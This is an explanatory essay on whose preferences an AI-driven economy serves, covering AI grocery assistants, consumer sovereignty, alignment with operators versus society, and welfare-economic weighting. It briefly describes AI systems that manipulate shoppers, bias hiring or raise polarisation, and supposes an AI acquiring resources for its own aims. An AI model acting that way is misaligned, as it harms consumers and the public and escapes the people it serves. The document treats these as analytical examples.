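# Whose preferences an AI-driven economy serves

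## Preferences, interests and what it means for an economy to serve someone

An economy is the set of arrangements through which people produce, exchange and use goods and services. Economists usually judge an economy by how well it gives people what they want. In a market economy, people express most of those wants by buying some things and not others, and firms change what they make in response. AI systems now play a part at many points in this process. They recommend products, fill shopping carts, write advertisements and do some of the work that used to earn people the money they spend. In an AI-driven economy, such systems would do much of the buying, selling, producing and managing. Economists, moral philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whose preferences such an economy would serve, and much of their disagreement starts with the words "preference", "interest" and "serve",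 which each have several meanings.

One example is a household that orders its groceries through an AI assistant. Instacart, a North American company, takes online orders for nearly 100,000 stores and finds a worker to collect and deliver each order. In 2026 it gave its customers an assistant, now called Clementine. When a customer types a request like "easy weeknight dinners for four", the assistant proposes recipes, checks the ingredients against a local store's current stock and fills a cart, drawing on the household's past purchases, according to Instacart's John Adams in *From idea to your cart in seconds, powered by 14 years*. The customer reviews the cart and must approve it before the order goes through.

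Her wants are only some of those that shape the cart. Even "the buyer" may be several people sharing an account, such as a child who eats the cereal and an adult who pays for it. Instacart wants orders and the data that come with them. Customers can also shop through a version of Instacart within ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025), which adds a second platform with a business of its own. Instacart's chief commercial officer told Modern Retail that the company shares less data with OpenAI than with its own assistant, so that the data stay "a competitive advantage" for Instacart and its grocers (*Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own*).

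Food brands also have an interest. Instacart took in more than 1 billion dollars from advertising and related services in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching*. By the company's own figures, 43% of the sales from its recipe advertisements go to customers who are new to the brand, so a brand pays partly to reach people who were not looking for it. PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026) reports that Instacart began testing advertisements in Clementine in December 2026. The supermarket chain Kroger included labelled advertisements in its assistant from the first day, according to Modern Retail's *Kroger’s AI shopping assistant has ads at launch* (2026). The grocer who sells the food wants loyal customers, Instacart's shareholders want profit, and the worker who collects the order wants decent pay for the trip.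 Regulators limit what all of them can do through rules on advertising, privacy and the sale of alcohol.

### What a purchase reveals

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not she acts on it. Economists write A > B for "she ranks A above B", and often represent a whole ranking with a utility function, which gives higher-ranked options higher numbers. An interest is what is in fact good for her, and people have long disagreed about what that is. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on the goals of AI systems, that even a plain instruction like "make us happy" could refer to pleasure or to satisfaction with one's life as a whole. On most views, though, people can prefer things that are bad for them.

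Economists can't observe a preference ranking directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Paul Samuelson gave the method its classic form in 1938. Suppose a household pays 115 dollars for cart A on a day when cart B would have cost 100. It chose A when it could have bought B, so A is "revealed preferred" to B. In general, someone who buys bundle *x* at prices *p* reveals a preference for *x* over every other bundle *y* with *p·y ≤ p·x*. If the same household later buys B when A costs no more than B, no fixed and strict ranking fits both purchases. The first purchase doesn't show whether the household preferred A to a cart that would have cost 140 dollars. A revealed preference is therefore always relative to prices and income, and the inference also assumes that the buyer considered everything she could have afforded.

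People also have preferences about their preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of the will on these second-order preferences in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compares two drug addicts, one of whom hates his addiction. This man wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. In passages quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt allows him to say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but does not mind which of them wins. Both men buy the drug, so nobody could distinguish them by their purchases. Second-order preferences also differ from interests, since a man who already works himself ill may wish he cared even less for rest.

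A single grocery order can show how revealed preferences, actual preferences, second-order preferences and interests differ. A woman with high blood pressure asks an AI assistant for her usual groceries, and it adds a bag of salted crisps. She approves the cart, so her revealed preference is for those crisps. Her actual preference is for another brand that the store sells at the same price, but the assistant did not show it and she did not look for it. She would rather not crave crisps at all, which is a second-order preference. Given her blood pressure, neither bag is in her interest.

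### Responding, satisfying, doing good

"The economy serves her" might mean that it responds to her choices, so that when she buys crisps, firms make more of them. It might mean that the economy satisfies her preferences, so that she gets what she ranks highest among the things she could have had. Or it might mean that the economy does her good.

In the example, the economy responds to her perfectly but neither satisfies her preference nor serves her interests. If the assistant had shown her the brand she likes best, it would have satisfied her preference but still harmed her health somewhat. It is also common for a policy to serve people's interests without responding to anything they buy. When a government has salt producers add iodine, it protects many people who never asked for iodine and may not know it is there.

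Companies easily confuse these senses because sales are what they can count. Orders placed with Instacart's assistant are larger on average than the platform's typical order of 113 dollars, and Adams takes this as a sign that customers find the tool "genuinely useful". The larger orders show that people approved fuller carts, but they are weak evidence of anything more. Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine* offers another explanation, that it is very easy to pay for everything the assistant recommends. The comparison is also loose, because it sets orders placed with the assistant up to mid-June against the average of all orders in the first quarter, and the people who tried the assistant may already have been planning a big shop. To find out whether the extra items satisfied anyone, Instacart would need to know which of them households would have picked if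 they had seen every alternative. It would need to know what people ate and how they fared afterwards to tell whether the items did them any good.

### Consumer sovereignty

The best-known claim that a market economy serves ordinary people is called consumer sovereignty. The economist William Harold Hutt popularized the phrase in his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). Earlier, the American economist Frank Fetter had compared the market to a democracy in which every penny is a vote, and Ludwig von Mises had called the consumer the lord of production. Hutt's definition is more political. He wrote that consumers are sovereign as long as they have not, as citizens, handed over to political institutions the power they exercise when they buy or decline to buy. He wanted economists to measure the achievements of a productive system only by how far it responds to consumers' will (quoted in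 DBx, 2019, *Quotation of the Day*).

Textbooks now use "consumer sovereignty" to mean both that consumers' spending decides what firms produce and that consumers know better than anyone else what is good for them. These claims are logically independent. Someone can think that people are excellent judges of their own good but that a few large firms decide what gets made, or that consumers control production but use that control badly.

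Hutt was close to the second position. Maxime Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, shows from the book and from Hutt's papers that he held up consumers' control as an ideal without assuming that people always know what is best for them. Hutt complained of the "appalling taste of today", doubted the social value of persuasive advertising, and thought that other people and groups shape everyone's desires. He still defended consumers' power because he valued liberty and tolerance above good taste. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, similarly reads Hutt as concerned with power in a free society, with only passing attention to consumers' welfare. Hutt also knew that the comparison with voting leaves out unequal wealth. In a 1932 letter he claimed for the market the validity and impartiality of the ballot box, "excluding the complication of unequal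 distribution of wealth".

His contemporary Frederic Benham rejected the view that advertising dethrones the consumer. He wrote in 1938 that a monarch remains a monarch even when his slaves advise and cajole him. This somewhat supports the claim about control, since a shopper who approves a sponsored pasta sauce has still decided which sauce sells. It doesn't support the claim about judgement, because a monarch who follows bad advice can ruin himself.

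The claim about judgement has had its own defenders. Abba Lerner argued for it in 1972 on grounds of respect. He recalled that when he was a boy, a teacher told him he did not want something he had just said he wanted, and that this hurt more than a refusal would have. Joel Waldfogel offered evidence in a 2005 paper, which found that people value the things they buy for themselves up to 18% more than the gifts they receive. This counts against friends and relatives who think they know better. But Waldfogel relied on the recipients' own valuations, so he tested whether givers can guess other people's preferences. His comparison leaves open whether those preferences match anyone's interests.

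Even economists who liked markets disliked the phrase "consumer sovereignty". One early reviewer of Hutt's book said he could not understand it, and another, Jacob Viner, thought "individual sovereignty" would have been better. Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, calls it a metaphor that had misled even the best economists, and objects that writers kept using it as an ideal against which free markets seemed to fall short. The phrase remained in use despite these objections. It also hides an assumption in arguments about who benefits from markets. The claim about control is only that the economy responds to people, so anyone who concludes that it does them good is relying on the claim about judgement.

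### Aligned with whom

AI safety researchers met a similar problem in defining alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit noticed that many definitions refer to "our" goals without specifying who "we" are, and distinguished direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on anyone else, and socially aligned when it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. The difference lies in what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

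Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias. The program infers race anyway from names and addresses, and its decisions are biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It does so, and political polarisation rises. Mark finds out and changes nothing. The system met its operator's goal, but social alignment failed. In a second version of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, which differ only in what Mark wants.

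Society's goals are harder to state than Mark's. In a vote among three options, one majority may rank A over B, another B over C, and a third C over A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, no rule for combining individual rankings always avoids this kind of inconsistency unless it adopts one person's ranking. Korinek and Balwit set a more modest standard, which can be met. They count a system as socially aligned if its choices never go against rankings that are generally agreed on. Society may agree, for example, that A is better than both B and C while remaining divided over B and C. But where people disagree, as they often do about economic policy, two systems that do opposite things can both meet the standard.

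Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they grant that these may be different parties. The household gives the grocery assistant, Clementine, its instructions, but Instacart built and runs it. Direct alignment, in Korinek and Balwit's sense, is then awkwardly alignment with Instacart. The household is among the people the system affects, so protecting it is a matter of social alignment. Their list of externalities includes a system that manipulates consumers into buying things on false pretexts.

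An economy as a whole has no operator, so direct alignment has no obvious counterpart there. An economy is aligned if it produces, to a high degree, what humans want. Alignment is explicit when people steer the economy on purpose through laws, taxes or public spending. It is implicit when it arises because firms and governments need people. A bakery that must sell bread to stay open, for example, will try to make bread that its neighbours like, even if no law requires it to. Implicit alignment lasts only as long as that need does. For both kinds, we still have to specify whether "want" refers to choices, preferences or interests, and whose wants count.

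There are five main answers to the question of whose wants an AI-driven economy would serve. The traditional answer is consumers, each in proportion to what they spend. Another is the owners of capital, who would receive the income from the machines and decide how to use it. States might direct automated production towards their own ends, such as revenue or military strength. The economy could also serve AI systems, if they came to control resources and act on their own aims. Finally, it might serve no one, because competition could push production towards results that no person, government or machine prefers.

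## How a market weighs one person's wants against another's

The traditional answer is that an economy serves consumers in proportion to what they spend. This answer has an exact form in welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges economic arrangements by how well off people are under them. Economists derive it from two theorems, a well-known one about waste and another about how much each person's wants count.

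### The first welfare theorem

An allocation, a full list of who gets what, is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, each person buys the bundle she ranks highest among those she can afford, each firm chooses its most profitable production plan, and supply equals demand. For the theorem to apply, buyers and sellers must take prices as given, so no firm can raise a price by holding back goods. Everything people care about must have a market, including side effects such as smoke, and buyers must know what they are buying. Whatever bundle a person has, there must also be a slightly different one she would prefer, which economists call local non-satiation.

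Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, gives a short proof that a competitive equilibrium leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose some other allocation would leave Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than the one she bought, or she would have bought it instead. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than the old one, because that person could then have afforded something better than what she chose. So the new allocation costs more in total than the old one. But the firms had already chosen the most valuable output they could produce at those prices, so they can't produce the new allocation.

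Pareto efficiency places almost no limits on how goods are distributed. Hammond's example is a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This is efficient if nothing could make the dictator better off and no slave could gain without someone else losing. Starvation can also be efficient if relieving it would leave some people who would have survived anyway worse off. In an economy of ten people, there is typically a nine-dimensional range of efficient allocations. Under the stricter assumptions of the second welfare theorem, competitive markets could reach almost any of them if a government first redistributed wealth in the right way. Without that redistribution, markets reach one of the few allocations compatible with the wealth people already have.

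### Negishi's weights

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

*α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ*

Each person's weight *α* is the inverse of her marginal utility of income, the extra utility she would get from one more dollar. Negishi assumed that extra goods never add more utility than earlier ones did, and that firms don't become more productive as they grow. He used the weighted sum of people's utilities as a step in proving that an equilibrium exists. Nobody in the economy actually calculates it.

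DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, derives the weights by considering a small transfer of bread from person *j* to person *k*. If the equilibrium maximises the weighted sum of utilities, a small transfer in either direction can't raise it, so *j*'s weight times *j*'s marginal utility of bread must equal *k*'s weight times *k*'s marginal utility of bread. Each shopper also arranges her spending so that the last dollar brings her the same utility whatever she buys, which makes her marginal utility of bread equal to the price of bread times her marginal utility of income. Both people face the same price, so it cancels. Each person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, and the people who gain the least utility from another dollar have the largest weights.

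If each person's utility is the logarithm of what she spends, her weight is her share of total spending power. An extra dollar is worth *1/w* to someone who spends *w*, and her weight is proportional to the inverse of that, which is *w*.

In a hypothetical economy of ten people, each unit of resources can become either food or computing. Nine people hold 1% of the spending power each and want only food. The tenth holds 91% and wants only computing. The equilibrium maximises the sum of *0.01 × ln(food)* for each of the nine, plus *0.91 × ln(computing)*. At the maximum, an extra unit of resources would add the same amount to the sum whoever received it, so *0.01/food = 0.91/computing*. Each food eater therefore gets 1% of the resources, and 9% become food in total. If all ten held equal spending power, with the same tastes and technology, every weight would be 0.1 and 90% of the resources would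 become food.

This is exactly what "dollar voting" means, a comparison of purchases with votes that Fetter had already made. The comparison is slightly unfair to markets, because in a winner-takes-all election computing would win with 91% of the votes and nobody would get food, whereas in the market the nine still get their 9%.

The weights depend on the assumption of logarithmic utility, but the outcome here doesn't. DeLong's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (Equitable Growth, 2003) assumes that marginal utility falls with the square of wealth, and one character tells a professor that the market gives Bill Gates about 400 million times the professor's weight. On that assumption, the computing enthusiast would have 8,281 times the weight of each food eater instead of 91 times, and 9% of the resources would still become food. Markets also don't respond to how strongly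 one person feels compared with another. If one of the nine began to get twice as much utility from every meal, her marginal utility of income would double, her weight would halve, and she would receive the same amount of food as before.

A character in DeLong's dialogue argues that economists who recommend markets while ignoring distribution are still choosing weights, because they treat transfers between people as making no difference to social welfare. Such transfers make no difference only if each person's weight is the inverse of her marginal utility of wealth.

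Climate economists do choose these weights. Many of their models recommend a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of emissions, by maximising a sum that gives richer regions higher weights, called Negishi weights. One reason is that equal weights would lead the models to recommend large transfers from rich to poor regions, which the modellers thought politically unrealistic. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, reran one such model, RICE, with everyone weighted equally and transfers still ruled out. The best single world price for 2025 rose by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, cumulative emissions were 21% lower than under Negishi weights. The single price rose mainly because Africa has the highest marginal damage from warming and the fastest population growth, and its preferred price is more than twice that of the United States. Lang compares the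 Negishi solution to "one dollar, one vote" and the equal-weight solution roughly to "one person, one vote". In Lang's theory, equal weighting could also lower the price, so the increase reflects the regions in this model.

### An economy with no human workers

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) applies price-based weighing to an economy in which no human works in production or management. He asks whether such an economy would have to be centrally planned or would still need competing firms. His answer comes from Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints.

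The model consists of goods and production processes. Process *k* runs at a rate *zₖ* and, per unit of activity, uses and produces fixed amounts of each good. The net output of good *i* is

*xᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)*

where *Endowᵢ* is the natural supply, such as land. No net output may be negative. Consumers get whatever production doesn't use up, at prices *pᵢ* at which they buy exactly that amount. The objective is consumption weighted by price, *Σ pᵢxᵢ*. Some goods never reach consumers, such as engines that all go into cars, and McAllester gives these internal goods a price of zero. A plan is optimal to first order if no small feasible change in the rates would raise the value of consumption at current prices.

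If engines sold for nothing, every engine plant would lose money. Kantorovich solved this with shadow prices, which are values derived from the optimisation instead of from shoppers. He showed that a plan is optimal to first order exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

Suppose one plant makes an engine using 2,000 dollars' worth of electricity, and a second plant uses the engine and another 8,000 dollars' worth of electricity to build a car that sells for 10,000. Electricity has an ordinary price because households also buy it. If the engine's shadow price is 2,000 dollars, both plants break even. Now suppose an unused process could make the same engine with only 1,500 dollars' worth of electricity. It would earn 500 dollars at that shadow price, so the original plan was not optimal. Switching to it would free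 500 dollars' worth of electricity for households. A planner looking for the best plan and a firm looking for profit would both make the switch.

This duality, as mathematicians call it, shows that planned and decentralised optima coincide to first order. The result concerns small changes around a resting point, and McAllester warns that a plan can pass the test and still be a saddle point or even a local minimum. The test can also miss a good that consumers would buy but have never been offered, because its price is treated as zero. His model assumes linear processes and a static economy, while a real economy would keep changing as technology improved. He leaves open whether an automated system that kept adjusting production could drift away from the objective.

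Prices change with output, so a system that maximised *Σ pᵢxᵢ* might cut the food supply if the price of food then rose enough to more than offset the smaller quantity. The optimality test avoids this by holding current prices fixed while comparing small changes. An automated planner would also have to treat prices as fixed, as a firm with no market power does.

The model also takes the distribution of money as given. McAllester notes that rich people have more votes in this system and that poor people's needs are more pressing. He thinks purchases would reflect human value better if everyone lived on the same basic income, but he then sets fairness aside. In the food-and-computing economy, both the 9% plan and the 90% plan pass his test, each with a different distribution of money. Under his zero-profit condition, no process in use makes a profit, so the value of everything consumers buy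 equals the value of the natural endowment. If markets ran this economy, the owners of land and other natural resources would receive all the income, and automation could change who those owners are.

### If an AI system can bid

McAllester defines prices by what human consumers buy, but the algebra works for any buyer with a budget and consistent demands. If an AI system acquired half of all the spending power in the food-and-computing economy and spent it on computing for its own purposes, the ten people's shares would halve, and food would fall from 9% of resources to 4.5%. Supply would still equal demand, every process in use would still break even, and no one could tell from the prices that half of the output now served no human.

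Whether this outcome is efficient depends on whose welfare counts. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) argues that the welfare theorem presupposes an answer, so economists have to decide this before they apply it. Perrier distinguishes four roles for an AI system: a tool, a delegate that chooses for someone else, an agent that counts because it directs its own economic activity, and a welfare subject that counts on moral grounds such as sentience. Perrier does not claim that any current system is conscious, and points out that a system can be a powerful bidder without having any welfare that counts.

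If the AI system in the example counts, the equilibrium is efficient, because any change that helped the ten people would make the system worse off. If it doesn't count, the same equilibrium is enormously wasteful, because giving its half of the resources to the ten people would benefit all of them and harm nobody who counts. As a delegate, the system would serve the ten only as far as its objective matched their welfare. Perrier shows that when a delegate chooses for a single person, the principal, her loss is at most twice the largest gap between the delegate's objective and her welfare, under some regularity conditions and with both on a common scale. But market data wouldn't show how large that gap was.

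### Where the weighing fails on its own terms

Even someone who accepts weighting by money should object when people's money doesn't count. Suppose the data centres in the ten-person economy pollute the farmers' water, and there is no market in clean water. The food eaters would pay something to stop it, but they have nobody to pay, so on this matter their weight is zero instead of 1% each. The standard remedy is to charge the polluter an amount equal to the total damage. Hammond derives this charge by adding up the marginal damage to everyone affected. The charge restores efficiency in principle, but it also brings back the original weights. If economists measure damage by what people would pay to avoid it, the charge for polluting poor people's water will be low.

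Public goods cause a similar problem. A flood wall protects everyone behind it, including those who paid nothing, so each resident has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and their spending understates how much they want the wall. Market power distorts the weighing more directly. Suppose the computing enthusiast also owns the only food company and charges three times what food costs to produce. The nine still spend their 9%, but only 3% of the resources go to food, and he spends the profit on more computing.

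Fixed costs raise a subtler problem, which McAllester's linear processes exclude by assumption. Milton Friedman praised markets because they make conformity unnecessary, unlike politics, where a majority decides for everyone. Waldfogel, who also ran the study of gifts, disagreed in *Preference Externalities* (1999). In his example, someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, will find it only if enough other people there want it too, because a restaurant must cover its fixed costs.

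Newcomers can even leave existing customers worse off. In one of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to survive. Five people will eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples. An apple seller serves all ten. Then five people arrive who will eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five, so the apple seller closes. The apple eaters get nothing, though they have as much money as before and want the same thing. If a seller needed only one customer, everyone would get their favourite fruit.

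Waldfogel looked for this pattern in 246 American radio markets, using data from 1997. Black and white listeners had sharply different tastes, and the number of stations aimed at black listeners grew with the local black population but not with the white population. He found some signs that groups reduced each other's options, but the version he published in 2003 is more cautious and describes the effects across groups as "much smaller and nonmonotonic". The evidence that groups benefit mainly from their own size is therefore stronger than the evidence that they harm each other.

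*Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) estimates radio stations' fixed costs and then calculates the welfare weights that would make the existing mix of stations the best one. The weights were two to three times higher for white than for black listeners, and one and a half to two times higher for non-Hispanic than for Hispanic listeners. Since broadcast radio is free to listeners, these weights don't come from what each listener pays. People with widely shared tastes can have extra weight even where everyone has the same income.

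### Local knowledge, consent and an equal start

The most influential defence of markets is about how they use knowledge, and has little to do with how they weigh people's wants. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no single mind ever has all the facts a planner would need, because they are scattered among many people. A shopkeeper knows which delivery is late, and a farmer knows which field has flooded. Hayek thought that practically everyone knows something useful that others don't, but that she can use this knowledge only if she makes the decisions that depend on it. Prices then let other people respond to what she knows without learning the details. *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, a cautionary essay on Hayek, describes the price a person bids or asks as a single number that conveys how strong her convictions are.

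Hayek's argument is a serious objection to a planner who claims to know every input and output in Kantorovich's equations. The objection may weaken if machines run all the processes and record what they use, but even then the planner would have to keep offering goods to people to find out what they would pay. The argument is a much weaker defence of the weight a market gives each person's wants, because a low bid for food looks the same whether the bidder isn't hungry or has no money. People with equal wealth would also use prices to share what they know, so the argument supports having markets under almost any distribution of wealth.

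Others defend the outcome by pointing to consent. Both sides of each trade prefer it to not trading, and nobody imposes the weights on anyone. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people acquired their holdings justly and every later transfer was voluntary, the resulting distribution is just, whatever it looks like. On this view, the 9% of resources that become food is not unjust in itself. But consenting to a trade shows only that a person prefers it to their alternatives, and someone with 1% of the spending power has few. Trades also affect people who didn't consent to them, such as Waldfogel's apple eaters, who lose their shop because of what other people buy. And Nozick's argument depends on how people acquired their holdings, which in McAllester's economy means how someone came to own the land.

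Ronald Dworkin took the question of the starting point further in *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981), using a market to define fair shares. In his example, shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island divide its resources by auction. Each gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auctioneer adjusts prices until everything sells and nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own. The price of a resource then measures what others give up when one person takes it. In the food-and-computing economy, this auction gives the 90% result. None of the nine food eaters would want the enthusiast's computing, but if he held 91% of the resources and they held 1% each, all nine would swap their holdings for his, so that division fails Dworkin's test.

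On this view, weighting by spending is fair when people start with equal resources, so the argument does not defend existing markets, where they start with unequal ones. Even an equal share of clamshells is not enough for someone who must spend most of hers on medicine. Dworkin proposed using taxes to compensate people for disability or a lack of marketable talent, based on the insurance they would have bought if everyone had faced the same risks. He offered no compensation for tastes that happen to be rare or expensive to satisfy, because he regarded the mix of tastes on the island as a background fact, like the quality of its soil.

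## How markets, institutions and ideologies shape what people want

Dworkin could treat the tastes on his island as fixed because nobody there was trying to change them. In a real economy, many people try to change each other's tastes. Firms advertise, schools teach, and neighbours show off what they have bought. Years in a job also change what a person cares about. An endogenous preference is one that an economic system produces or changes, and that people then use to judge the same system. If many preferences are endogenous, a market could respond perfectly to what people want and economists still wouldn't know whether it had made people better off.

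### Created wants

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that rich countries had lost the usual justification for producing ever more, which is that production satisfies urgent wants. He held that a want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. A want that somebody else had to create is therefore not urgent, least of all when the process that satisfies it also helped create it. He also claimed that as a society gets richer, production creates more and more of the wants it satisfies. This happens passively when one person's new car makes the neighbour want one, and actively when firms advertise.

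Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to find him those goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and each attempt to satisfy them stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith concludes only that economists can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production, because their welfare "may be the same".

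Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, attacked the first premise. He thought innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn nearly all others by seeing what is available and what other people enjoy. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and schools deliberately teach children to like them. He argued that if wants were unimportant because production created them, literature would be worthless. Hayek agreed that production influences wants but denied that any producer determines them, because each competes with all the others and with the example of the consumer's friends. He conceded that if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

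Hayek is right about the premise. Galbraith had also argued that wants that depend on persuasion can't be pressing, because a hungry man never needs to be told that he needs food. But people don't always know what they urgently need, as with a sailor who has scurvy and may need to be told that he needs lemons.

Galbraith's argument about the demons is harder to answer, because it works even if learned wants can be important. It requires only that creating a want and then satisfying it can leave someone where she started. A reader who learns to love Trollope gains something she didn't have before, but a woman who pays to have her teeth whitened after an advertisement makes her ashamed of them may only have got back to not minding about them. Buying the novels and paying for the whitening add to sales in the same way. So Galbraith's modest conclusion survives, though he offered no way to measure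 how much of a country's output leaves people where they started.

### Stable tastes, and the race for distinction

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, rejected the idea that advertising changes tastes at all. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain every change in behaviour by a change in prices, incomes or knowledge. On their account, people don't ultimately want the goods in shops. They want things like health or music appreciation, which they produce at home from goods, time and skill. In the simplest version, a household gets an amount

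*Z = g(A) · x*

of what it wants from *x* units of a product, where *A* is advertising and *g* is how much the household believes each unit provides. If the product costs *p*, the thing the household really wants costs *p/g(A)*.

Suppose a buyer thinks a 60-dollar bottle of perfume provides two units of glamour, at 30 dollars each. If advertising convinces her that it provides three, at 20 dollars each, she may well buy more perfume, though she cares about glamour just as much as before. Stigler and Becker explain a growing love of music similarly. Listening builds skill, so each later hour provides more appreciation. Past heroin use reduces the euphoria from each dose, so people whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost will take more heroin but get less euphoria. In a later chapter with Kevin Murphy, introduced in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker treated advertisements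 as complements, which are goods that make another good more valuable, as cream does for strawberries.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can directly prove their thesis that tastes are stable, and ask readers to judge it by its results. The thesis is useful because it makes economists look for a change in price or knowledge before they conclude that tastes have changed. But almost any change in behaviour can count as a change in some unobserved skill or belief, so the thesis is partly true by definition. It is also less reassuring about welfare than it first seems, because by their own account the advertisement works whether the household believes it "correctly or incorrectly". If the perfume is no more glamorous than before, the buyer has a stable taste for glamour but a false belief about the perfume, and her purchase is no evidence that she got what she wanted.

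Their treatment of fashion raises a different worry. They suggest that fashionable goods provide social distinction, which is scarce. One person usually gains it at someone else's expense, so others have to follow the new fashion just to keep their place. This can happen without advertising. *Chunky Shoes* (2013) describes a model in which relative nonconformists adopt a new style first. As it spreads, it starts to appeal to people who want to resemble them, and eventually to conformists. John Maynard Keynes thought that the desire to be superior to one's fellows might be insatiable, because the general level keeps rising. Hayek answered that people who go short of food to dress respectably still have important unmet needs. They do, but a higher income might not meet those needs, because they might spend it on better clothes.

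### What markets teach

Advertising may not be the strongest influence on what people want. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviewed evidence on how markets and other economic institutions shape people, and judged that deliberate persuasion seemed no more powerful than the other influences researchers had studied. He counts values and habits as preferences if they last long enough to explain what a person does in new situations. By this definition, a bonus that makes someone work harder changes her preferences only if she goes on behaving differently in other situations.

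Markets change how people see a choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues described this game to some players as dividing ten dollars and to others as an exchange with prices. Some proposers won their role in a quiz, while others got it by chance. Proposers in the most market-like version offered significantly less. Bowles reads this as evidence that markets bring out self-interest people already have, and he knew of no evidence that the effect outlasts the setting. He also cites research on Rwanda, where people who inherited family land had to share it with relatives short of land, but people who bought land did not.

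Payment can also crowd out other motives. In William Upton's field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, people with a strong record of giving were substantially less likely to donate if they were offered money. Later evidence is mixed. Sethi's *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* describes a lottery that Ohio ran in 2021 for people vaccinated against COVID-19. Some researchers found that it raised vaccination rates, and others found a negligible or possibly even negative effect. Cash raised vaccination rates in Sweden but had negative effects on hesitant people in an American trial. Bowles warned against blaming markets in particular, because close supervision and imposed deadlines seem to undermine motivation too.

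Slower effects work through norms and upbringing. Institutions determine who deals with whom and for how long. A trader who will never see a customer again has less reason to build a reputation for honesty than one who sees her every week. Daily tasks can also shape attitudes. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke found that doing different sets of tasks for under four hours shifted people's attitudes on apparently unrelated subjects. Parents may then pass on what their work has taught them. The sociologist Melvin Kohn found that parents with closely supervised jobs valued obedience in their children more, while those with more freedom at work valued self-direction more.

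In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets, the opposite of what we would expect if markets simply made people selfish. They were also higher where people's livelihood required more cooperation beyond the family, and together these two factors explained 68% of the variation between groups. Fifteen groups is a small sample, and fair-minded groups may find it easier to trade. Still, the result is compatible with Hoffman's, because a market setting might make people bargain harder in the moment even if a lifetime of dealing with strangers teaches them to treat strangers fairly.

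Armin Falk and Nora Szech concluded from a 2013 experiment with laboratory mice that markets erode moral values. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died. When people chose alone between ten euros and a mouse's life, 46% took the money. In another version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72% of sellers accepted ten euros or less, and in a larger market 76% did.

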